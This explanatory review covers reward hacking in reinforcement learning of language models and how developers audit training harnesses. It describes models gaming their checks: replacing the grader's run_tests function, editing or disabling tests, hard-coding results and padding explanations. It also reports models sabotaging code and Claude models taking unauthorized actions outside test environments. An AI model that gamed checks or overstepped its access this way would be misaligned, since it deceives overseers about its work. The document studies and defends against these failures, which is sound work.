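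The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it, the initial false-positive rate fell but the outcome got worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the reward now pushed the model consistently in one direction.

When the error caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. The collapsing runs needed it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct sums.

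### The same tasks with two test suites

These errors were artificial, and an ordinary weak test suite might do less harm. Rajan, whose audit measured how many repair tasks accept a wrong patch, had called for testing this directly by training on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same tasks. Zhang (2026) did this with MBPP in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

One set of runs rewarded answers that passed MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other rewarded answers that passed the extra tests from MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per task, and didn't run the originals. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the 250 training tasks, the five random seeds and the 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang then scored both sets of trained models on 292 other tasks, using extra tests. Zhang repeated the whole design with two other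 models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before the relevant data existed.

Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model. A task's leakiness is the share of answers that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original tests. If ten answers pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

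The audit predicted well which tasks would give unearned reward. Across 216 tasks, the Spearman rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded attempts that were false positives was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 after controlling for difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A leakiness of zero is less informative if the model rarely passes. If none of four passing answers is a false positive, the true value could still be as high as 0.60.

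Some of these "false positives" were correct programs that failed because the extra tests were faulty. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 from the main model's runs, using written rules to exclude faulty tests, invalid inputs, disputed conventions and timeouts. That left 47.6% as real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36 to 61%. The figure was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. For the other two models, 45% and 63% were real bugs, although the model with 63% was audited least thoroughly.

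This wrong code had little measurable effect on ability. The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training but ended only 0.20 points behind on the held-out tasks. The 90% interval for this difference runs from 0.42 points in favour of the original tests to 0.74 points against them. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound is well below that.

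That margin is generous, though, because training didn't improve the models much. With either suite, the main model gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the result rules out a large absolute loss but not a substantial loss relative to what the model learned.

False positives also didn't become more common, staying at about 15% of the main model's rewarded attempts throughout training. Zhang offers some evidence that training mostly rewarded mistakes the models were already making. Among answers that passed only the original tests, the untrained models produced nine of 11 persistent kinds of wrong output at least as often as the trained models did. The models didn't converge on a single bug either, as the task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different.

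In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. When correct programs also passed, they received the same advantage as the false positives, so the update did not favour wrong programs over correct ones.

Zhang ran new experiments of 800 steps with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama to see whether 400 steps had been too few. None of the 12 runs met the preregistered criteria for growth. The evidence against growth is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder, because the Llama runs could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote very short programs, so the results provide little evidence about a large model that spends hours on a task and has many more ways to satisfy a test.

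On held-out tasks that were themselves leaky, the main model did 1.60 points worse after training with the original tests, a possible sign of harm. But DeepSeek-Coder did 1.39 points better, and Zhang treats neither result as established.

### A task with an exact answer key

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer damage in a very different task. A program allows or blocks a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

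The true score combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of causes that the explanation names). Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this score and against several imperfect versions of it. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

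Suppose a program blocks a request because of the user's role and the destination, and the model could give four explanations. A recall-only check ignores irrelevant features, and an outcome-only check looks only at whether the explanation says "blocked":

| Features named | True score | Recall-only check | Outcome-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and four irrelevant features | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
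| One cause | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One irrelevant feature | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Of the six pairs, the recall-only check orders four correctly. It ties the top two explanations, which counts as half an error, and wrongly ranks the second above the third, so its selection error is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. The outcome-only check ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random. Since GRPO only compares attempts within a group, a verifier that gives every attempt too much reward does no harm if it ranks them correctly.

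In the audit, the outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504. A "sufficiency" check, which tests whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, had an error of 0.208. But it never penalises extra features, so a model can score well by naming nearly every feature.

The model learned to exploit the gap in the sufficiency check. After 150 steps of training with this check, its reward on held-out cases was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, it named eight features when only three had determined the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average over two runs.

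The outcome-only check failed differently, by giving no signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so every attempt in a group usually received the same reward and the advantages were zero. The true score ended at 0.714, not clearly different from where it started.

Some imperfect checks did no measurable harm. One used an outdated set of access rules and gave rewards that were much too low, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly. Training with it produced true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as training with the exact score. A single run with a language-model judge that had a selection error of 0.090 also did well, reaching 0.865.

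Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the gap between a run's final true score and that of the run trained on the exact score. They propose that damage is roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that give any signal. In their original experiments, damage was 2.3 times as large for the same product when the verifier was optimistic, meaning that it overestimated quality on average. An optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good work.

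The size of the effect didn't replicate. The researchers ran the sufficiency experiment ten more times with different software, varying the model, the numerical settings and the random seed. The damage was positive in all ten runs, and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers couldn't explain the drop, which wasn't accounted for by changes in the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm the original 2.3.

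A test on 14 real access policies was inconclusive. The policies usually had only one or two causes to name, and the starting model already did so well that even the exact score gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The selection errors suggest which verifiers to worry about, but they don't predict the size of the loss.

### Loopholes that are easy to learn

In Zhang's runs, a bug that passed on one task usually didn't help on the next, but naming more features worked on nearly every case that Arunkumar and colleagues used. Some coding harnesses have loopholes that are just as general and even easier to exploit.

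One such environment uses medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. It has the loophole that Li and colleagues use to study budgeted audits, where the grader calls `run_tests` even if the response has replaced that function. The prompt mentions the function's name but not that the model can replace it. Before training, Qwen3 4B cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.4% chance of containing at least one such answer. On a hard problem, however, that answer may be the only one in the group to pass, which gives it an advantage of 3.75.

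The model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of a 200-step run, 79% of its answers on evaluation problems passed only because of the replaced function. Another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. Models trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of their answers, so ordinary coding practice doesn't explain the cheating.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simpler environment around an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it can answer 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can change the target or make the test accept anything. A separate program checks the answer against the original problem.

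Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the loophole, though it was available to all of them. The others got better at the game. The results changed when Khalifa and colleagues first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, as developers often do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this imitation training. During reinforcement learning, however, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B peaked at 80 to 90%, while their ability to solve the game declined.

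Models differed in how easily they learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated after the same preparation. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20%, but reached about 80% with a smaller set of examples when at least 5% of them showed cheating. The examples also seem to have influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5 7B disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target to a number it could reach.

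*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result in this environment when 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. Training on the test result alone quickly taught the model to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, nearly matched training on the true score and kept cheating very low. The honest 90% of the demonstrations presumably provided enough good examples for learning the second reward.

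Filtering data by test results can therefore pass a harness's faults on to the next stage of training. In SWE-smith's training data, Rajan's reviewers judged 6.9% of the rewarded patches they tested to be wrong. Many were honest mistakes rather than cheating, so it is uncertain whether they would have the same effect.

### Behaviour outside the training tasks

A model that learns an exploit on one task may also cheat on others. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat in the number game also cheated on ordinary coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, by copying values from visible tests or hard-coding the results.

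Ordinary scores can hide such a habit. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on real access policies, the model that had learned to name too many features got the highest combined score, 0.779. It named almost every feature that mattered, which raised its recall to 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702, tied for the lowest.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports much wider effects. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's own coding environments that were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave harmfully in situations unrelated to the reward, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Instructions that presented cheating as acceptable during training, a technique called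 inoculation prompting, greatly reduced this wider harm, even though the model still learned to cheat.

The instructions worked without changing which attempts the harness rewarded. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned about its own conduct, such as that it breaks rules when doing so is rewarded. Zhang points out that the bugs in the MBPP experiment look like honest attempts that happen to be wrong, so the model has no cheating to generalise from. This is a plausible reason to expect weak tests to cause less of the wider harm, but Zhang didn't test it.

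An August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, suggests that the spread can be limited. They trained a model on deliberately flawed environments, and its bad conduct reportedly stayed mostly within settings that looked graded. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because how far a habit spreads may depend on the instructions and the model's other training. The finding matters for testing because a model that misbehaves mainly when it appears to be graded could seem fine in casual conversation and still cheat on its next training tasks.

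### Why weak tests were harmless in one experiment and damaging in others

The most important difference is probably whether the same exploit works on many tasks. In the LeetCode environment, the same few lines of code could earn a reward in every group. Zhang's pass counts imply about 6,400 attempts per run, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times. A systematic error rewards the same bug whenever it appears, but if the bug works on only one task, three appearances give training little chance to reinforce it. Longer training on a small set of tasks might therefore reinforce bugs that were harmless in Zhang's runs, although doubling the number of steps had no visible effect.

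The exploits also differed in how much of the task they let the model skip. A program that misses an edge case is often mostly correct, and training on it may still teach the model something useful. A model that replaces the grader's function doesn't need to write a solution. Conditional advantage measures this difference, which may explain why Zhang's models kept improving while some of those in Countdown-Code got worse at the game.

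Another difference is how much improvement the weaker checks could prevent. With the sufficiency check, the true score fell by 0.064 during training and ended 0.204 below the average for training on the exact score, so more than two-thirds of that gap was missed improvement. Zhang's main model improved by only about 2 points with either test suite, so the weaker tests could not have prevented much improvement.

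Whether a model finds the loophole also matters. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code never learned to use the loophole without prior examples, and MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model information about hacks before training. An audit of the harness alone would find the loophole but wouldn't show whether the model was likely to exploit it. The auditor would also need to sample the model before training and check the data used to prepare it.

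A gap found before training therefore predicts where unearned reward will go, but it predicts harm much less reliably. To judge how dangerous a confirmed exploit is, an auditor can try it unchanged on other tasks, measure how often the untrained model uses it, and check whether the attempts that use it are otherwise good. The lookup table for `days_in_month` would be useless on any other task. A configuration file that makes the test runner report every test as passed would work throughout the collection, so the auditor should fix that exploit first, even if only one attempt in a thousand has used it.

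## Deciding whether to scale a run, and auditing it as it grows

An audit will often find some exploits that work throughout a collection and others that work on a single task. The developer then has to decide whether to repair tasks, drop them, or start training and watch what happens. Deciding in stages makes sense because attacking 1,000 tasks costs a few hundred dollars, while training on them can cost millions.

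### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a developer has bought 1,000 code-repair tasks for $500 each. The full run will make 800 attempts at each task, and each attempt costs $3 in computing. That comes to $2,400 per task, which matches the approximate figure Barber and Denain cite, and $2.4 million for the run. The tasks and results in this example are invented, and the thresholds are illustrative judgements not based on any experiment.

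1. *Audit the harness.* The auditor grades the reference fix and the unrepaired code on every task. Thirty tasks give the wrong verdict on one of the two, so she sets them aside. A model then attacks the other 970 tasks three times each and gets wrong work accepted on 190. Most of the exploits work on a single task, but one is a configuration file that passes all 970 when she tries it unchanged. She moves the grader to its own container and repeats the attacks, which now succeed on 160 tasks.
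2. *Run a pilot.* She trains the model for 25 steps on 200 of the tasks, chosen at random, with 64 groups of eight attempts per step. Each task comes up eight times, which gives training some chance to reinforce even an exploit that works on only one task.
3. *Read passing trajectories.* She draws one passing attempt per task from the last five steps. Fifty tasks have no passes, which leaves 150 attempts to read. In nine of them (6%) the agent downloaded a newer release of the package and copied the fix. Knowing this, she can count the downloads in the network logs without reading any more trajectories. They occur in 0.5% of passing attempts in the first five steps and 6% in the last five.
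4. *Repair or drop tasks.* She replaces the package registry with a local store. For each of the 160 loose tasks, a model writes new tests, and she keeps a test only if the exploit fails it while the reference and several other correct solutions pass. This works for 140 tasks, and she drops the other 20. She also repairs ten of the 30 tasks she set aside and drops the rest, leaving 960.
5. *Repeat the pilot.* She starts again from the original model, because the one from the first pilot has already learned to copy. This time two of 150 passes are unearned, and neither exploit is becoming more common.
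6. *Scale.* She starts the full run, and audits again whenever the model or the harness changes.

| Stage | Illustrative threshold for continuing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harness audit | No exploit works unchanged on more than 1% of tasks | $5,600 |
| Pilot | At least half the groups contain both passes and failures | $38,400 |
| Reading | Fewer than 5% of passes are unearned, and no exploit is spreading | $1,350 |
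| Repairs | Known exploits fail, and the honest pass rate falls by at most 2 points | $6,600 |
| Second pilot and reading | The same as for the first | $39,750 |

These costs assume two weeks of engineering at $5,000 a week, attacks at Rajan's price of about 30 cents per task, thorough audits at $9 per trajectory, and test writing at $10 per loose task. The total is $91,700, or just under 4% of the cost of the run. If a flawed run were a complete loss, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one such loss in 26 runs. Somebody might notice the problem and stop the run early, which would lower the loss.

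The 5% threshold is the hardest to justify. In Zhang's experiment, about 15% of the main model's rewarded attempts were false positives, with little measurable harm. But that share stayed flat throughout training, while the copying in this example spread. If the odds of copying kept rising at the same rate, about 45% of passes would be copies 20 steps after the pilot ended. So the auditor has good reason to address a small share that is growing quickly before a larger one that isn't.

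A pilot this short would miss some serious exploits. Qwen3 4B, for example, took 80 to 100 steps to discover the `run_tests` loophole in the LeetCode environment. At the model's initial cheating rate of 0.09%, the pilot's 12,800 attempts would contain about 12 cases, and a random sample of 150 passes would probably include none. Searching every answer for a function named `run_tests` would find them all, but only if the auditor already suspected that trick, which is why the harness audit comes before the pilot.

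### What a pilot can forecast

Reward saturation is the easiest problem to forecast. It occurs when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, so the group gives no training signal, and it can appear within a few steps. Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict the kind of failure from the share of pilot steps with any signal, the verifier's selection error, and whether the verifier overrates answers.

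A saturated pilot can mean that the tasks are too easy or that the checker accepts nearly anything, so the auditor has to read some of the passing attempts to find out which. A saturated run may also be harmful. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their outcome-only run with another random seed, the reward stayed at its maximum throughout, but the true score ended 0.094 below that of the run trained on the exact score.

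The pilot should use the same model and training settings as the full run. Training on a flawed check caused no clear damage to a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, but the damage was 0.087 for a version that differed only in having more preparatory training. Gradient clipping, an optimiser setting that limits the size of each update, also mattered. When the verifier misread 15% of the features at random, the true score ended at 0.678 with clipping but collapsed to 0.083 without it.

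Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* that measuring how often a model cheats before training isn't enough to forecast cheating during training. They recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. Some models that cheated more often before training reached onset later than models that cheated less. Onset also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

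They therefore built a simulator that learns from a few completed runs how hacking spreads. For each problem it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws attempts from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here *S*ₜ holds the probabilities for all problems at step *t*, and *B*ₜ records the attempts drawn. The term α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both can affect problems that were not in the batch, because a model rewarded for a trick on one problem may try it on others.

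Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each set-up gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The forecasts were more accurate because onset varies so much between runs that five are a small sample, whereas the simulator can produce 100 with little compute.

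The forecasts also helped the researchers choose the order of the problems. Four orders that they designed by hand and selected with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. They confirmed this in real training runs. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many of the alternatives, possibly because honest passes become rare once training reaches the hard problems. It also began earlier with more attempts per problem, since a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

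However, a better order only delays the hacking, because the loophole remains and a model could still find it in a longer run. The simulator also needs earlier runs in which models hacked, a detector that recognises the hacks, and the same pool of problems. A developer can therefore use it to predict when a known exploit is likely to become dominant, but not to identify unknown exploits.

### Estimating exploits that are still rare

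The research group EleutherAI has tried to forecast exploits that are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Its method uses importance sampling, which means drawing from a source where a rare event is common and then correcting for the difference:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning in between. EleutherAI calls this copy the donor.
2. Have the donor reason about a problem, and keep the first few words.
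3. Have the original model continue from those words, and check whether it produces an exploit.
4. Weight each exploit by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would have started with those words and *q* is the probability that the donor would. Average over all attempts, counting those without an exploit as zero.

For example, if an opening has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the donor, each exploit that follows counts as 0.0001.

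EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, with coding problems that each had one of 26 kinds of loophole. The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint the method put the exploit rate at 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates were much closer, though some exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The early error arose mainly because the donor's openings mention exploiting the checker, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. Of 56 exploits found at the 15th step, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By the 44th step, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits. An auditor who searches a pilot's reasoning for suspicious words would therefore miss most exploits early on, when she most needs to find them.

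The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. The AUC was 0.90, rising to 1.00 with one more checkpoint. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that later exceeded 10% has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 1.00 is a perfect ranking.

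EleutherAI acknowledges that this test was easy. It had 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from one that had. The model also learned exploits by imitation, which is much more predictable than discovering them through reinforcement learning. Until somebody tries the method on real reinforcement learning runs, it is promising as a warning sign but gives weak grounds for clearing a run.

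A clean pilot with one model family is also weak evidence about another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded about 35% of the time when asked to hack. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. However, the 4B version of Qwen learned the LeetCode loophole and used it in most answers. The result depends on the combination of model and loophole, so the pilot has to test the combination that the developer plans to train.

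Many of the apparent hacks in these runs were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed incomplete tests. A gap between the reward and a stricter check can therefore grow without any new exploit, so somebody has to read the attempts behind it to find the cause.

### Checking some of the passes during training

Once a run is under way, the developer can keep checking some of the passing attempts with a strong verifier, such as a full test suite. It is more reliable than the weak verifier, the lighter check that normally determines the reward, but uses too many resources to run on every attempt. Li and colleagues ask which passes to check and what reward to give an exploit that the strong verifier catches.

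Which passes to check depends on how strongly GRPO would reinforce them. In a group of 16, its formula gives each pass an advantage of 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four pass, 0.56 if 12 pass and zero if all pass. If all the passes in a group are exploits, checking a lone pass therefore changes the update 6.7 times as much as checking one of 12.

The reward for a caught exploit matters just as much. In the LeetCode environment a pass earns *a* = 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns *b* = 0.5. A natural choice is to give the caught exploit 0.5, the same as any other failure. Li and colleagues instead recommend 2*b* − *a*, which is −2.5. This is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. The table gives the advantages in a group of 16 with four passes, assuming that the strong verifier checks all four:

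| Reward for a caught exploit | Exploit, if all four passes are exploits | Exploit, if two of the four are honest | Honest pass in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | +1.68 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 (*b*) | 0 | −0.37 | +2.56 |
| −2.5 (2*b* − *a*) | −1.68 | −1.94 | +1.94 |

When all the passes in a group are exploits, giving them the ordinary failure reward of 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the model. The group no longer reinforces the exploit, but it doesn't discourage it either, and exploits in unchecked groups are still reinforced. A reward of −2.5 does discourage the exploit. The ordinary failure reward also discourages it when the group contains honest passes, because the exploit's reward is then below the group average, but such groups are rare on hard tasks.

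Some developers give confirmed hacks the same reward as any other failure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a method for training coding agents that sets this reward to zero and keeps only groups with both passes and failures. If every pass in a group turns out to be a hack, the group contains only failures, so the method drops it and the model learns nothing from those hacks.

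Li and colleagues' own method, low-pass budgeted audits, sorts the groups by number of passes and checks whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until it has used its budget. Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 passes, 30 in total, and the budget is a third of them, or ten checks. The method checks the first three groups, which takes seven checks. The fourth group has eight passes and only three checks remain, so the method checks that group with probability 3/8. It does not check the group with 15 passes.

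They tested this on LeetCode from a point in training where 24% of attempts were already hacks, and continued for 40 steps with a budget of a third of the passes. All the audited runs used the −2.5 reward:

| Which passes the strong verifier checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | near zero |
| Whole groups in random order | 36 to 52% |
| Single passes at random | 46 to 56% |
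| None | 53% |

When the groups with the fewest passes were checked first, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This method used about half as many checks as either random method, because its budget shrinks as the exploits stop passing. In one comparison on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which the model can edit the test, the hack rate was 0.08%, against 50% when random groups were checked.

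When caught exploits received the ordinary failure reward, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones. In single LeetCode runs with that reward, hacking remained at 46% when the eight groups with the fewest passes were checked at each step, and at 42% when eight random groups were checked. With the −2.5 reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes reduced hacking to 0.04%. Even checking every pass was unreliable with the failure reward. Three such runs ended with 1%, 8% and 21% hacks.

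There is also a minimum share of passes that must be checked. On LeetCode, checking a fifth was enough, but with a tenth, hacking stayed at 40 to 45%. Combining a much heavier penalty with the one-tenth rate suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned.

Li and colleagues could usually tell in advance whether an audit would work. They took about 1,000 problems, sampled attempts from the model at the start of the run, and calculated the total advantage that exploits would receive after the planned audit. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would disappear. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had registered beforehand. The size of the total was less informative, since one design with a more negative total did worse in training.

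### Unbiased audits and noisy updates

Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes is a biased way to audit, because the method may never look at a group where nearly everything passes. Li and colleagues compare it with an unbiased method that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed in October 2026. That method audits random groups and enlarges each correction to make up for the groups it skipped. If *q* is the probability of auditing a group and *Z* is 1 when the audit happens and 0 otherwise, the advantage becomes

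$$\hat A = A_{\text{weak}} + \frac{Z}{q}\,(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{weak}})$$

where *A*_weak is the advantage before the audit and *A*_full is the advantage after checking every pass in the group. On average the result equals *A*_full. But suppose a group's four passes are all exploits and *q* is 1/4. Three times out of four the exploits keep their +1.68, and the fourth time they get about −11.7. The average is −1.68, as it would be with a full audit, but no single update is anywhere near it.

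This noise seems to reduce accuracy. In Countdown-Code, the unbiased method reduced hacking to between 0.35 and 2.2%, but accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with low-pass audits. A full audit has the same average update without the noise, and its accuracy came within about two points of the low-pass method's, though the low-pass method used only 28% as many checks. On LeetCode, the two budgeted methods performed similarly, although accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

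Sakib and colleagues studied how accurately their method estimates the full audit on fixed trajectories, without training a model. They favour auditing groups with many passes because that makes the estimate less variable. Li and colleagues favour groups with few passes because an uncaught exploit gains most there. When Li and colleagues audited these groups more often while keeping the unbiased correction, accuracy rose by 6.8 points, though in only one run.

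### When the stronger check is also wrong

All these results assume a reliable strong verifier whose errors don't depend on what the model does. In both environments, the strong verifier is a nearly exact program that takes little compute, so the researchers could have used it to check every output. No such program exists for most code-repair tasks, and training with a strong verifier that consistently misses certain errors would push the model towards those errors.

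The −2.5 reward also makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose one of 16 attempts solves a hard task honestly, and the strong verifier wrongly rejects it. Its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75, so training discourages the only correct solution as strongly as it should have encouraged it. With the ordinary failure reward, the advantage would be zero. Low-pass audits concentrate on these groups. Yao and colleagues' cheaper audit would therefore be a poor strong verifier, since their full audit upheld only about half of its refutations. The strong verifier would also have to examine the trajectory, because additional tests wouldn't catch a copied fix.

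Cost is another obstacle. In the 960-task run, each step makes 512 attempts. If 40% pass and the strong verifier checks a third of the passing attempts, it makes about 68 checks per step. At $9 each, these checks would add roughly 40% to the computing bill, or more than $900,000 over the whole run. Auditing for only 40 steps would cost about $24,500, which is affordable as a response to a spreading exploit. But Li and colleagues followed their 3- and 4-billion-parameter models for only 40 steps, so it is uncertain whether the exploit would return after the audits stopped.

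### Finding out when hacking began

If an exploit spreads, the developer needs to know when it started to choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment with known faults in its reward, to test how well a language-model agent can identify when an exploit started from training logs. A language model judges answers to open-ended questions, and a second judge adds a bonus for a feature unrelated to quality, such as praising one's own answer. The researchers can see both scores, so they know when the bonus starts to drive training.

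Qwen3 4B was trained on eight combinations of bonus and dataset and learned to exploit six of them. The log-reading agent saw the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring criteria, but not the separate bonus. It compared answers from early and late in the run, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured the change, and narrowed down the step at which it began.

| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Runs missed |
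|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, better of two models | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, best of four models | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, worst of four models | 420 | 0 |
| Monitor that reads each step's reasoning separately | 217, over three runs | 3 |

The best agent came within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs. It was off by 82 steps in the sixth, where the model adopted a rewarded format so gradually that reasonable definitions of the onset differ by 142 steps. Monitors that looked at each step separately did worse, presumably because an answer that praises itself looks unremarkable unless it is compared with earlier answers.

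This method is better suited to choosing a checkpoint than to raising an alarm, because the agent had the later part of the log to compare with. All six runs contained hacking, so the errors don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a clean run. The rewards also came from judges, and each run had only one planted fault.

CHERRL also suggests how a pilot run might help predict when hacking will emerge. Over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers measured whether the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers. Features that tended to occur in good answers were exploited sooner. On one dataset, a favoured word that was slightly more common in good answers took over at step 116, while self-praise, which was less common in good answers, took until step 478. This evidence comes from only six runs, and an auditor would need to know which feature to measure.

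### When to audit again

An audit tests one harness against one attacking model. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5, the share of hackable tasks rose from 22% to 58% although the tests hadn't changed, so the attack should be repeated with each new model. A change to shared grading code calls for rerunning the known exploits and a varied set of correct solutions. New training settings call for another pilot, even with the same model and harness, because Deng and colleagues found that changing the settings alone can make hacking start earlier.

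The model also changes during the run, so the developer of the 960 tasks might read 50 passes every 100 steps. These figures are illustrative too. She might stop immediately if the score jumps on only one collection of tasks, which is how Poolside discovered its leak. Saving checkpoints between audits limits how much training she loses if she has to go back.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

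Both companies paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 after their agents acted without authorisation outside their test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real computer systems in three incidents because of a misconfigured evaluation environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then paused its unreleased models' training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, some high-risk environments remained paused until Anthropic could review them by hand or update its monitoring tools.

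In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage such behaviour, and has added to its tests a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

In August, OpenAI described stricter security requirements for training and evaluation involving its Astra models or any cyber-related work. A significant number of workloads were to stay paused until it moved them to environments that met the new standard, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI also said it was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had focused on frontier training runs and internal deployments.

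These statements give the companies' reasons for pausing work and, in general terms, the conditions for resuming it. They omit how many environments failed a review, how often the graders accepted wrong work, and what error rate is allowed when an environment reopens. OpenAI's requirements mainly concern containment, but an environment completely cut off from the internet can still give full marks to a wrong patch.
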